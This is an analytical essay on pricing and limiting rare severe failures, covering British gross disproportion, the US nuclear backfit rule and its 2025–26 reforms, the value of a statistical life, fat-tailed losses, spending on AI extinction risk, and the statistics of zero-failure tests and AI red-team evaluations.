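Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose limits for services built on language models. They separate failures with a defensible price, such as a refund issued in error, from those that people can only rank by severity, such as a serious clinical error or a leak of sensitive personal data. The operator chooses the system with the highest value of

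U − λ × (running costs + Σ p_k × L_k),

where U is the expected value of correctly completed requests, p_k is the probability per request of priced failure k, L_k is the damage it does, and λ converts costs into the units of U. Running costs include retries and human review. Severe failures do not appear in the sum. Each has a fixed budget ε_k instead, and the operator may consider only systems with p_k ≤ ε_k. No amount of useful work can compensate for exceeding a budget.

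Abbas and her colleagues say the budgets must hold for each affected group, not just on average, and for low-value as well as high-value requests. They also say the operator should not set the budgets alone, because it gains from loose ones. They report no experiments and do not say how large any budget should be. If Navaie is right that AI lacks the data for a meaningful numerical target, an operator may also be unable to tell whether it is within its budget.

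Because the budgets apply to each request, the permitted harm grows with the number of requests. A budget of 1 in a billion allows an average of one severe failure a year at a billion requests a year, and ten at ten billion. Like any rule that only sets a ceiling, the formula also does not reward doing better than the budget. Suppose a cheap filter would lower the probability of a severe failure from 9 in 10 billion to 1 in 10 billion. The system is already within the budget without the filter, so adding it only raises running costs and lowers the score.

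### Gross disproportion

British law avoids the problem by requiring further improvements below the ceiling. The usual starting point is *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. The unsupported side of an underground roadway had collapsed and killed a miner, and his widow sued. The law required mine owners to make such roadways secure unless this was not reasonably practicable, and the Board objected to the cost of supporting every roadway. Lord Justice Asquith held that an owner must weigh the risk, before any accident, against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner is excused only by showing that this sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, which must be insignificant in comparison. The Board lost because it had not shown this.

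Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 uses the same phrase, "reasonably practicable", and also puts the burden of proof on the employer. The employer has to show that a safety measure clearly isn't worth its cost, whereas a demand for proof of a useful effect requires the measure's proponent to show that it is.

The tilt towards safety can be written as a *disproportion factor* F. The company must adopt a measure when

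F × p × r × L > C,

so the break-even effect falls to C / (F × p × L). HSE has no formula for F. Its guidance says that the factor should rise with the risk, and refers to figures that HSE gave the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear plant in the 1980s. These were up to 3 for workers, about 2 for members of the public at low risk, and about 10 for members of the public at high risk.

HSE's guidance on cost-benefit analysis gives the example of a chemical plant with 25 years left to run. Each year, the plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an explosion that would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. With HSE's standard values for deaths and injuries, eliminating this risk is worth about £9,300 over the plant's remaining life.

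| Disproportion factor | Most the company must spend to eliminate the risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | £9,300 |
| 3 | £27,900 |
| 10 | £93,000 |

Using a factor of 10, HSE concludes that spending up to about £93,000 to prevent the explosion might be reasonably practicable, and that a company using a lower factor would have to justify it. If a £50,000 safety valve would prevent the explosion, the company must install it at a factor of 10 but not at a factor of 3.

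Weighting safety by a factor of 10 changes the decision as much as a loss ten times as large would, so it lowers the monitoring system's break-even effect from 20% to 2%. Neither can justify a measure expected to raise the risk.

### The US backfit rule

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) combines a limit with a cost test in its *backfit rule*, which governs when it may order changes to plants it has already licensed. The rule appears in *Backfitting*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR). If a change is necessary for "adequate protection" of public health and safety, the NRC must order it. The NRC may consider cost when choosing among adequate methods, but not when deciding whether the plant must meet the standard. It also needs no cost analysis to make a plant comply with existing rules or to redefine what protection is adequate.

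Any other change must bring a "substantial increase" in overall protection, and that increase must justify the change's direct and indirect costs. The NRC has to document its analysis. Relevant factors include the change in risk to the public, workers' exposure to radiation, the cost of downtime, and the possibility that a more complicated plant will be less safe.

NRC's *Commercial Non-Power Production or Utilization Facilities* (2026) traces the rule to 1970, with major amendments in 1985 and 1988. The 1988 amendment came after a federal appeals court struck down the 1985 version because it seemed to let the NRC consider cost when deciding what adequate protection required.

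Once protection is adequate, the American rule is much less favourable to safety measures than British law. The table compares them for four invented changes to a reactor. The comparison uses a disproportion factor of 10 for British law and treats a change as justified under the American rule when its benefit at least equals its cost.

| Change | Expected loss avoided | Cost | US backfit rule | British law |
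|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends an unacceptable risk | $10 million | $200 million | Required | Required |
| Large gain, moderate price | $10 million | $8 million | Required | Required |
| Large gain, high price | $10 million | $30 million | Not required | Required |
| Small gain, low price | $200,000 | $100,000 | Not required | Required |

The change in the last row would bring benefits worth twice its cost, but the American rule excludes it because the gain isn't substantial. This is partly reasonable, because the estimate of a very small gain may be wrong, each modification can introduce new faults, and a stream of minor orders would occupy engineers who have more important work. But many small gains could add up to a large one, and the rule lets the owner decline each of them.

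In 2012, after the previous year's accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, the NRC's staff recommended filters for the containment vents of about 30 American reactors of similar design. The filters would trap radioactive material if operators had to release pressure. The benefits that the staff could quantify did not cover the cost, so they based their recommendation partly on benefits they couldn't quantify. In 2013 the commissioners ordered sturdier vents but not the filters. If the commissioners had judged the filters necessary for adequate protection, the cost would not have mattered. The backfit rule doesn't define adequate protection numerically, so whether cost counts depends largely on the commissioners' judgement.

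### What the 2025–2026 reform changed

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, directing the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. As of 17 July 2026, the backfit rule in the eCFR still required a substantial increase in protection and a justified cost, and exempted changes needed for adequate protection from both tests. In January 2026 the NRC extended the rule to commercial facilities that aren't power plants, such as a planned factory for medical isotopes, so their owners can now also insist on the two tests. Non-commercial research reactors remain outside the rule, but the law already requires the NRC to regulate them as little as its duties allow.

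The executive order also called for "stringent thresholds" on design changes that the NRC may demand once construction has started. In response, NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule from July 2026, proposes changes for plants that use a pre-approved design. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC could no longer order a change to such a design for the sake of "increased standardization". This is a modest restriction, because standardization concerns how alike plants are more than how safe each one is.

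Other parts of the proposal allow more weighing of risks against benefits. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) explains that the NRC would keep its preference for siting reactors where few people live, but would allow more populated sites if a comparison of societal risks and benefits supported them. The NRC estimates that the whole proposal would save it and the industry $1.86 billion, or $802 million with future savings discounted at 7% a year. The executive summary gives no figure for any change in accident risk.

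A separate NRC proposal from the same month would make a larger change of principle by deleting the standard that radiation exposure should be "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA), while keeping the legal exposure limits. ALARA has been part of American regulation since the 1970s and, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear regulators remove requirement*, applies even to exposures below those limits. The law firm Pillsbury describes the replacement as a graded system, in which precautions such as shielding and extra planning become stricter as doses approach the limit. The NRC had already left the term out of Part 53, its new licensing route for reactors (Campbell, 2026, in *Navigating Nuclear*).

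The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says that the agency is "not lowering the standard for safety", and the dose limits would indeed not be relaxed. But an operator whose workers were well below the limit would no longer have a general duty to look for cheap further reductions. Some worthwhile reductions will be lost if cancer risk is proportional to dose even at very low doses, as the NRC has long assumed, though the duty has been wasting money if such doses are harmless.

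As of 1 September, Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed both proposals as due to become final in February 2027. In October 2026 the NRC finalised a narrower rule that lets applicants for commercial licences reuse test data from government reactor projects. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the NRC says it will still review safety independently, that it has lost many experienced staff, and that the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts. The NRC must produce an analysis before ordering most backfits, so a smaller staff could mean fewer orders even if the tests for ordering one stay the same.

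### The precautionary principle

Gross disproportion still requires an estimate of the risk, whereas the *precautionary principle* is meant for dangers that nobody can yet estimate well. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This gives little help in choosing a measure.

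The philosopher Daniel Steel develops a more exact version of the principle in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). Anyone applying it has to state how strong the evidence of danger must be, how bad the harm must be, and what precaution should follow. The precaution must also be proportional, which for Steel means *consistent* and *efficient*. It is consistent if the same standard, applied to the precaution itself, does not rule it out. It is efficient if it has the smallest costs and side effects of the consistent precautions.

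Suppose the chemical company decides to act against anything that could plausibly cause an explosion. An ageing pressure vessel could cause one, so the company considers the monitoring system. But false alarms that distract the operators could plausibly cause an explosion too, so the system fails the consistency requirement. Replacing the vessel may meet the requirement. If two replacements would be equally safe, the company should choose the cheaper one on grounds of efficiency. The company could also require documented cases instead of a plausible mechanism. If vessels of this type have cracked elsewhere and there is no record of operators being distracted, the monitoring system meets the consistency requirement.

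The main attraction of these requirements is that the company can apply them without estimating a probability. But it can't use either one to decide when a precaution is too expensive, unless the expense would itself do comparable harm. Two careful people can also disagree about what is plausible, and their disagreement may change the decision.

### Risks on both sides

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids both acting and not acting, because both carry risks. Keeping a new drug off the market protects patients from its side effects but leaves others untreated. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

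Japan's shutdown of its nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident is a possible example. Fossil fuels replaced nuclear power, electricity prices rose, people used less energy, and more of them died in very cold weather. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimate that these deaths outnumbered those from the accident itself. That comparison doesn't settle whether the shutdown was a mistake, because it leaves out the future accidents the shutdown might have prevented. It does show that a precaution can cause deaths that are easy to overlook when assessing the safety of nuclear plants.

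Steel's consistency requirement partly answers Sunstein. A rule against plausible causes of mass death can require a weapons filter on an AI model without forbidding the filter, since blocking a chemistry student's question is not a plausible cause of mass death. Sunstein accepts special precautions against catastrophe in some circumstances. But when acting and not acting could both plausibly lead to catastrophe, the principle doesn't settle which to do, and decision makers have to compare how likely and how bad the two outcomes are.

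A different objection to gross disproportion is that money spent on a weak safety measure can't save lives elsewhere. HSE's example values a death at about £1.3 million, so a company that applies a factor of 10 will spend up to £13 million to prevent one. Tengs and Graham, in *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving* (1996), examined 185 life-saving measures that together cost the United States about $21 billion a year. They estimated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures would save about 60,000 more lives a year, roughly doubling the number saved.

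But nobody controls that $21 billion as a single budget. A mine owner who is excused from supporting a roof will not spend the savings on vaccinations. The objection is more serious for a hospital group with a fixed safety budget. Multiplying every benefit by 10 would not change the ranking of its options or give it more money. Applying that factor only to the most frightening hazard would take money from measures that prevent more deaths.

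### Reasons for a factor above 1

Defenders of disproportion reply that it corrects for uncertainty about the risk. This is right when a company has used a central estimate of the risk, because expected loss depends on the average, which can be much higher. Suppose the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve, and there is a 5% chance that the true risk is at least k times the central estimate. The average is then

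exp(½ × (ln k / 1.645)²)

times the central estimate. For k = 10 this is about 2.7, and for k = 34 it is about 10. HSE's factors of 3 and 10 would therefore be reasonable corrections for a company that was this uncertain and had ignored it. The size of the loss can be skewed in the same way.

A company that has already averaged over the possibilities, as in the example of the two experts who disagreed about an AI disaster, would count the same uncertainty twice if it then gave safety extra weight. The correction can also reduce a mitigation's estimated benefit. If the estimate of its effect comes from the manufacturer, the true effect is probably smaller.

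The other reply concerns people who did not choose the risk. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Starr compared accident rates and concluded that people accept voluntary risks about a thousand times as great as involuntary ones. The figure is crude, since Starr assumed that people are content with the risks they currently run, but the distinction matters to many people. Abbas and colleagues apply this distinction to AI services by setting a fixed budget, by default, for harm to people who did not accept the risk.

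A factor of 1 already counts the neighbours' losses in full, so this argument needs a reason for the company to go further. The best reason is that the neighbours never agreed to a price. Official values for preventing a death usually reflect what people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk, and someone may reasonably demand much more before letting a company impose a risk on them for its own profit. The case is weaker when the same people bear the risk and pay for the protection. A nuclear plant's neighbours may also buy its electricity, and if a disproportionate safety measure raises their bills, they might prefer to spend the money on safer cars or a warmer house.

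## Can a severe failure be given a price?

The chemical company's $2 million monitoring system was worth buying because an explosion would cost $1 billion. Accountants can estimate the part of that sum that comes from wrecked equipment and lost production. The rest is mostly deaths and injuries. Governments have priced these for decades, although people who favour fixed safety limits doubt that anyone can, or should try.

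### The value of a statistical life

The *value of a statistical life* (VSL) is what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death, divided by the size of the reduction. In an example from Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, people will pay $10 on average to lower their risk by 1 in 100,000, so the VSL is $10 × 100,000, or $1 million. A town of 100,000 such people would together pay $1 million for a measure that prevents one death on average, without knowing whose. The VSL is not what they would pay to rescue a particular neighbour, or what any of them would accept in exchange for dying.

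Economists estimate what people will pay to reduce their risk of death through surveys or by studying their choices, such as whether they buy safer cars or take riskier jobs. Suppose two jobs differ only in that one carries an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year and pays $1,420 more. If workers are indifferent between them, their value of a statistical life (VSL) is $14.2 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives this figure for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million. The increase reflects inflation and higher real incomes.

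Britain's Department for Transport valued a road death at a little over £2 million in the early 2020s. Its figure goes back to a 1997 survey of 167 people. The rail industry has its own figure, which RSSB, the industry's safety body, revised in 2025–26, according to its *Risk and Safety Intelligence Updates*. The American figure is several times higher than the British one, partly because incomes are higher and partly because American agencies rely heavily on wage studies.

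Wage studies assume that workers know how dangerous their jobs are and could take safer ones. They also measure small risks, and the results don't extend to large ones. Someone who pays $1,420 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death can't pay a thousand times as much to avoid a 1 in 10 risk. This limit on risk size matters less for the chemical plant because, although the explosion would be a disaster, the monitoring system lowers a single neighbour's yearly risk by only about 1.5 in 10,000, which is the kind of risk the studies cover. At the American VSL, that reduction is worth about $2,100 a year to each neighbour.

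### What American agencies changed

In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided to value a child's life at $26 million, twice the value for an adult. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal regulations, to reinstate the 2003 edition of Circular A-4, its guidance on cost-benefit analysis. The Commission's *Withdrawal of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2026) restores a single VSL for all ages. The Commission now also considers itself bound by OMB's guidance, in which the highest value is about $16 million in 2023 dollars.

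The Commission had good reasons to doubt that a child's life should be valued at twice an adult's. The evidence came from four surveys, including one of parents in Milan, and none of them concerned product accidents. The value assigned to a person's life would also have halved on their eighteenth birthday. The Commission also objected that some of the differences between adults and children weren't statistically significant, but this is a weaker reason, because surveys this small could easily miss a real difference.

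The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) went much further and stopped putting a dollar value on the health effects of fine particles and ozone. It announced the change in its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), which accompanied a January rule on emissions from gas turbines. EPA writes that its earlier estimates gave the public "a false sense of precision". It particularly objects to using a national average benefit for each ton of pollution avoided, since the benefit depends on where the pollution goes and how many people live there. It also thinks the health effects are more uncertain where the air is already fairly clean. Until it trusts its models, it will report tons of emissions and describe the health effects in words.

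The resulting analysis puts the turbine rule's net saving at between $6 million and $87 million for 2025 to 2032. That estimate excludes any change in deaths or illness, although the rule tightens the limits for some turbines and loosens them for others. Utility Dive reports that EPA had expected the rule as first proposed to bring net benefits of up to $340 million, partly through better health.

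EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, wrote that the agency "will still be considering lives saved when setting pollution limits" (ABC News, 2026). The change may also have only a modest legal effect. Lawyers at Arnold & Porter point out in Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) that the Clean Air Act requires EPA to set limits without weighing industry's costs against priced health benefits. Presidents added the cost-benefit analyses through executive orders. But these analyses help officials choose between versions of a rule and defend their choice in public. Richard Revesz, a law professor quoted in KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026), expects officials to find health benefits easier to ignore when only the costs have a dollar figure.

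Resources for the Future, an economics research institute, replies that EPA has published ranges and confidence bounds for decades and that expert panels repeatedly approved its methods. The costs to industry are uncertain too, yet EPA gives figures for them. This reply is convincing because EPA could have published wider ranges if its old estimates looked too precise. Without any figures, it is impossible to tell whether the benefits are likely to exceed the costs.

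The gap became more important in September 2026, when EPA repealed limits on carbon emissions from power plants. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Revokes Limits on Power Plants’ Climate Pollution* (2026), EPA claimed the repeal would save $370 million but gave no figure for the cost to public health. The Biden administration had estimated that the limits would prevent 1,200 deaths in 2035 alone. The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026) gives EPA's former value of a statistical life as roughly $11.7 million. At that value, preventing those deaths would be worth about $14 billion, far more than the $370 million saving. But Schwartz, in *Trump EPA repeals coal, gas power plant pollution limits*, reports a claimed saving of $310 billion. If that figure is right, one year's deaths can't show whether the repeal is worthwhile.

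### The break-even loss

People who can't agree on the price of a failure can ask how bad it would have to be for the mitigation to pay. If the mitigation costs C, the baseline risk is p and the mitigation removes a fraction r of it, the *break-even loss* is

L = C / (p × r).

For the monitoring system, this is $2 million / (0.01 × 0.3), or about $670 million. If the yearly risk of an explosion is 0.1% instead of 1%, the result is about $6.7 billion.

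| Yearly risk | Break-even loss if the system removes 30% of the risk | If it removes 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $670 million | $2 billion |
| 0.1% | $6.7 billion | $20 billion |
| 0.01% | $67 billion | $200 billion |

OMB's Circular A-4 recommends this kind of calculation when an agency can't put a value on important benefits. It can show that people who disagree about the price of a failure should still make the same decision. If a manager thinks an explosion would be as bad as losing $1 billion and a neighbour thinks $50 billion, they should both want the system when the risk is 1% and the system reduces it by 30%. At a risk of 0.1%, the decision depends on whose figure is used, and the calculation can't settle that.

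The same method can give a break-even value for a single death. Suppose an explosion would do $300 million of damage and kill 20 people. To reach the break-even loss, the deaths would have to account for another $367 million, or about $18 million each. A company using the official value of $14.2 million per death would narrowly decide against the system. Its managers would still have to judge whether $18 million is too much to spend to prevent a death, but that is easier to discuss than the price of an explosion.

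Break-even analysis is less useful when people disagree about the probability, as the two experts on AI disasters did. In the table, varying only the yearly risk changes the break-even loss by a factor of a hundred.

### Train brakes and rear-view cameras

In 1988 a crash at Clapham Junction in London killed 35 people. The official inquiry recommended equipping Britain's railways with *Automatic Train Protection* (ATP), which monitors a train's speed continuously and brakes if the driver is about to pass a red signal. In 1994 British Rail and Railtrack, the company taking over the tracks, estimated that ATP would cost about £750 million, or about £14 million for each death prevented. The official value for preventing a road death was then under £1 million. The government accepted that a national system wasn't worth the money. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, the highest that Britain's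 safety regulator had suggested, the railways would not have had to install it.

Britain instead adopted the Train Protection and Warning System, which brakes a train that passes a fitted signal at red or approaches it too fast. It protects less well than ATP, especially at high speed, but was much cheaper to install. In August 1999 the government made regulations requiring it. Two months later, before the new system was in place, 31 people died at Ladbroke Grove in London when a train passed a red signal and hit another, the kind of crash ATP is designed to prevent.

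The crash doesn't show that the earlier decision was wrong, although it made it look terrible. The 1994 estimates implied that ATP would prevent roughly 54 deaths over its life, and an average like that for rare crashes has to include some very bad ones. At £1 million a death, ATP would have had to prevent 750 deaths to be worth buying. Someone who thinks the government should have bought it has to put a much higher value on preventing each death, or explain why deaths on trains count for more than deaths on roads.

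British rail companies must do whatever is reasonably practicable to control risks, but they don't always compare costs and benefits carefully. The Office of Rail and Road's *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* describes a review of how companies estimate costs and whether they test reasonable practicability systematically. The review, published in March 2025, made ten recommendations.

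The United States made the opposite choice about rear-view cameras. Congress had ordered better rear visibility in a law named after Cameron Gulbransen, a two-year-old whose father accidentally backed over him. In 2014 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated that requiring cameras in new vehicles would cost $546 million to $620 million a year and bring monetised benefits of $265 million to $396 million. It issued the rule anyway, arguing that the figures left out important considerations. Many victims are small children who can't protect themselves, and the driver is often a parent.

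For the rule to break even, these considerations had to be worth between $150 million and $355 million a year, or $9 to $22 for each of about 16 million new vehicles. Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House's regulatory review office while the agency was working on the rule, later argued that easier driving alone might be worth that much. Many buyers would probably pay $22 for a camera that helps them park.

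HM Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, accepts this kind of reasoning. Its *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* includes a commitment to make clear that a project isn't automatically poor value when its measured benefits are smaller than its costs. The size of the gap still matters. The cameras cost at most 2.3 times their monetised benefits, and a few dollars of convenience for each car could make up the difference. ATP cost more than 14 times the official value of the deaths it would have prevented, and it is hard to think of an omitted benefit worth that much.

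### Losses without an upper limit

The number of people on the trains or near the plant limits how bad a crash or explosion can be. For some failures, nobody knows the limit, and expected loss may then depend almost entirely on extremely unlikely outcomes. Whether it does depends on how quickly the probability falls as the loss grows. The table shows two invented cases. A loss ten times as large is a hundred times less likely in the thin-tailed case, but only five times less likely in the fat-tailed case.

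| Loss | Yearly chance, thin tail | Expected loss | Yearly chance, fat tail | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 100 | $10 million | 1 in 100 | $10 million |
| $10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | 1 in 500 | $20 million |
| $100 billion | 1 in 1 million | $100,000 | 1 in 2,500 | $40 million |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 100 million | $10,000 | 1 in 12,500 | $80 million |

The expected losses add up to about $11 million with a thin tail, however far the table continues, but with a fat tail each row adds twice as much as the one before, so the total grows without limit.

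The economist Martin Weitzman proved a result of this kind in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He showed that fat tails can arise from ignorance. If outcomes follow a bell curve but the analyst has too few data to know how wide it is, allowing for that uncertainty gives a Student's t-distribution, in which extreme outcomes are much more likely than under the bell curve.

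Weitzman combined this with a standard assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to poorer people. A catastrophe that lowers the logarithm of consumption by x multiplies the value of an extra dollar by e^(ηx), where η measures aversion to risk. That multiplier grows exponentially with x, while the probability of such a catastrophe falls only as a power of x, so the average of e^(ηx) is infinite. On these assumptions, there is no limit to how much people today should give up to guarantee one more unit of consumption in the future. Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem".

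The climate economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He showed that the result depends on both very fat tails and the assumption that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. That assumption implies that a society would give up almost everything to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of ruin. People don't behave this way. Governments, for example, spend only modest sums watching for asteroids. Nordhaus also argued that societies can learn as the climate warms and change course before the worst outcomes occur.

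Nordhaus is right that nobody should take the infinity literally, and Weitzman didn't think anyone would pay an infinite amount. Weitzman avoided that conclusion by limiting how bad a catastrophe could be, using something like a VSL for civilisation, and stressed how much the answer depended on the limit. In the fat-tailed example, the total is $70 million if losses can't exceed $100 billion, $150 million if they can reach $1 trillion, and $310 million if they can reach $10 trillion. We can't work out which limit to use from evidence about ordinary failures.

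An infinite expected loss wouldn't help with choosing a mitigation. If the expected loss is infinite without the mitigation and the mitigation removes 30% of the risk at every level, the expected loss is still infinite with it. The method needs some limit on losses to compare the two.

### Charles Jones on AI and extinction

The economist Charles Jones applied the ordinary value of a statistical life (VSL) to human extinction. According to DT Next, he at first thought the question "too open-ended to be usefully addressed by standard economics". *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) first calculates that if American policymakers value a life at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of that, or $100,000 a person. This is more than a year's GDP per person (about $86,000).

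Jones estimates that spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified if the risk arises within the next two decades. Dividing $100,000 by 20 years gives a similar figure of $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP per person. This calculation assumes the money removes the whole risk. If it removed only a tenth, the justified spending would fall to about 0.6%.

His full model therefore includes how likely extinction is, how soon it might happen and how well spending reduces the risk. For most of the values he tried, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified, even without counting the welfare of future generations. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different combinations of values. The best level of spending averaged slightly more than 8% of GDP across all the simulations. It was zero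 in about a third of them, where the risk was negligible or spending did too little to reduce it, so it must have averaged about 12% in the rest.

These averages depend on how often Jones assumed in the simulations that spending works, and nobody has good data on that. The average of the best budgets also may not be the best budget for a government that doesn't know which simulation is closest to the truth. If a small early budget would show whether safety research works, the government might start with that.

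Using the $10 million figure is also questionable. It comes from studies of risks about a hundred times smaller than 1%, and people probably pay less per unit of risk when the total is large enough to lower their living standards. Jones supports his estimate with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality risk of around 0.3%. At a VSL of $10 million, eliminating a 0.3% risk would have justified spending $30,000 a person. At today's income, 4% of GDP is about $3,400 a person. So the pandemic shows that a country will make large sacrifices to prevent deaths, but Americans gave up far less than that VSL would justify, unless the measures removed only about a tenth of the risk.

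Even a VSL of $1 million would justify spending about 0.6% of GDP a year to remove a 1% risk of extinction within 20 years. This supports Shulman and Thornley's broader claim, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Longtermists, who give great weight to people who may live in the distant future, could justify spending even more. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments can't use that argument, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

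### The price implied by refusing to set one

In *Priceless* (2004), the economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling reject putting a price on lives. They argue that economists measure what people pay to avoid small risks and then treat the result as the price of deaths. A regulator can also learn little from a worker's choice of job about a child who breathes someone else's pollution. Analysts tend to leave out whatever lacks a market price but include the costs to industry. Ackerman and Heinzerling want officials to consider the lives at stake, fairness and cost together, without converting them all into dollars. Many people share their discomfort, including jurors in cases against companies that priced lives.

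Economists usually answer that refusing to set a price still implies one. When Britain turned down ATP, it chose not to spend £14 million per death prevented. If the repeal of the American power plant limits saves $370 million and allows 1,200 deaths in 2035 alone, it makes sense on cost grounds only if each death is valued at less than about $310,000. Officials can still consider deaths when the analysis leaves out a figure for them, so Marshall Burke, an environmental economist, exaggerated when he said EPA had put "zero value on human life". But without a figure, nobody can check how much weight officials gave those deaths.

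The economists' answer is correct, but turning down ATP doesn't reveal how much Britain valued preventing a death, because any value below £14 million is consistent with that decision. An official who limits every neighbour's risk to 1 in 10,000 will spend different amounts per death prevented at different plants, and may think that is fair. Implied prices are most useful for finding waste, as when a hospital group spends $20 million to prevent one death and declines to spend $200,000 to prevent another.

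Evidence could settle some of the dispute. Researchers can compare EPA's rules from before and after 2026, and if the agency increasingly passes up cheap ways to prevent deaths, that would support Revesz's prediction. Larger surveys could test whether people value a 1% risk in proportion to a 1 in 10,000 risk, and how much more they ask for when a company imposes the risk on them. If the plant's neighbours understood the danger and most of them named a sum for which they would accept it, the company would have a price to which they had, to some extent, consented. Many might refuse any sum. Whether the company may then run the plant anyway is a moral and political question that a better estimate of the VSL would not settle.

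## What can tests show about failures too rare to appear in them?

Even if the chemical company and its neighbours agreed on the price of an explosion, they would still need to know how much the monitoring system lowers the risk. Counting explosions won't tell them. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the yearly risk from 1% to 0.7%, with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the company would need about

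(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.007 × 0.993) / 0.003² ≈ 11,600

plant-years of operation with the system and as many without it. With ten plants, that would take about 2,300 years. The engineers' estimate of 30% must therefore come from something other than explosions. Whichever of the four views the company holds, it needs some estimate of this kind.

### The rule of three

Tests for severe failures often end without a single one. If each of n independent trials has a probability p of failure, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is only 5%:

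(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom claimed that their operations had no complications. The approximation is good for more than about 30 cases.

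*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one has caused none in 167. The upper bound on the new agent's reaction rate is 3/167, or 1.8%, so the data are compatible with it being 12 times as dangerous as the old one. If the two were equally dangerous, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no serious reactions in 167 patients.

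Multiplying the bound by the amount of use gives the number of failures that could still occur. A million test conversations without a failure put the failure rate of an AI service below about 3 in a million, but with 100 million conversations a day, the service could have 300 failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the testers would notice every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of zero events to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long.

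An upper bound is also a poor estimate of a failure's rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators want companies to apply the rule of three to side effects that never appeared in their trials. When such a side effect turns up after launch, the rule can make it look more common than it is.

Someone minimising expected loss needs the average risk, which depends heavily on the prior when the test data contain no events. With a flat prior, the average risk of a reaction to the new contrast agent is about 0.59%. Winkler and colleagues also try a prior that averages the old agent's risk, with a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is less than five times the old one. This lowers the average risk by a factor of 27, to 0.022%.

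They argue that using the upper bound out of caution can backfire. One author's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. Using the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate in Bayes' theorem gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. Using the average false-positive rate, based on a prior informed by medical experts, gave 5.3%, so the cautious bound made the disorder look only about a third as likely.

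### How many clean prompts are enough

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but not how low that bound must be before a company may release an AI model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that threshold from the losses. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Kaur calls its mathematics elementary, but it shows the size of the problem unusually clearly.

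Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model. If it is unsafe, it gives a harmful response to a fraction p of test prompts, and if it is acceptable, it does so half as often. The *likelihood ratio* of a clean test is the probability of seeing no harmful responses from the unsafe model, divided by the same probability for the acceptable one:

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unsafe by the likelihood ratio Λ gives the odds after the test, so if Λ is near 1, the test barely changes the odds.

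Let L be the *loss ratio*, here the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of a needless delay. Releasing the model has the lower expected loss when the odds that it is unsafe are no higher than 1/L. A clean test is therefore good enough if

Λ ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds).
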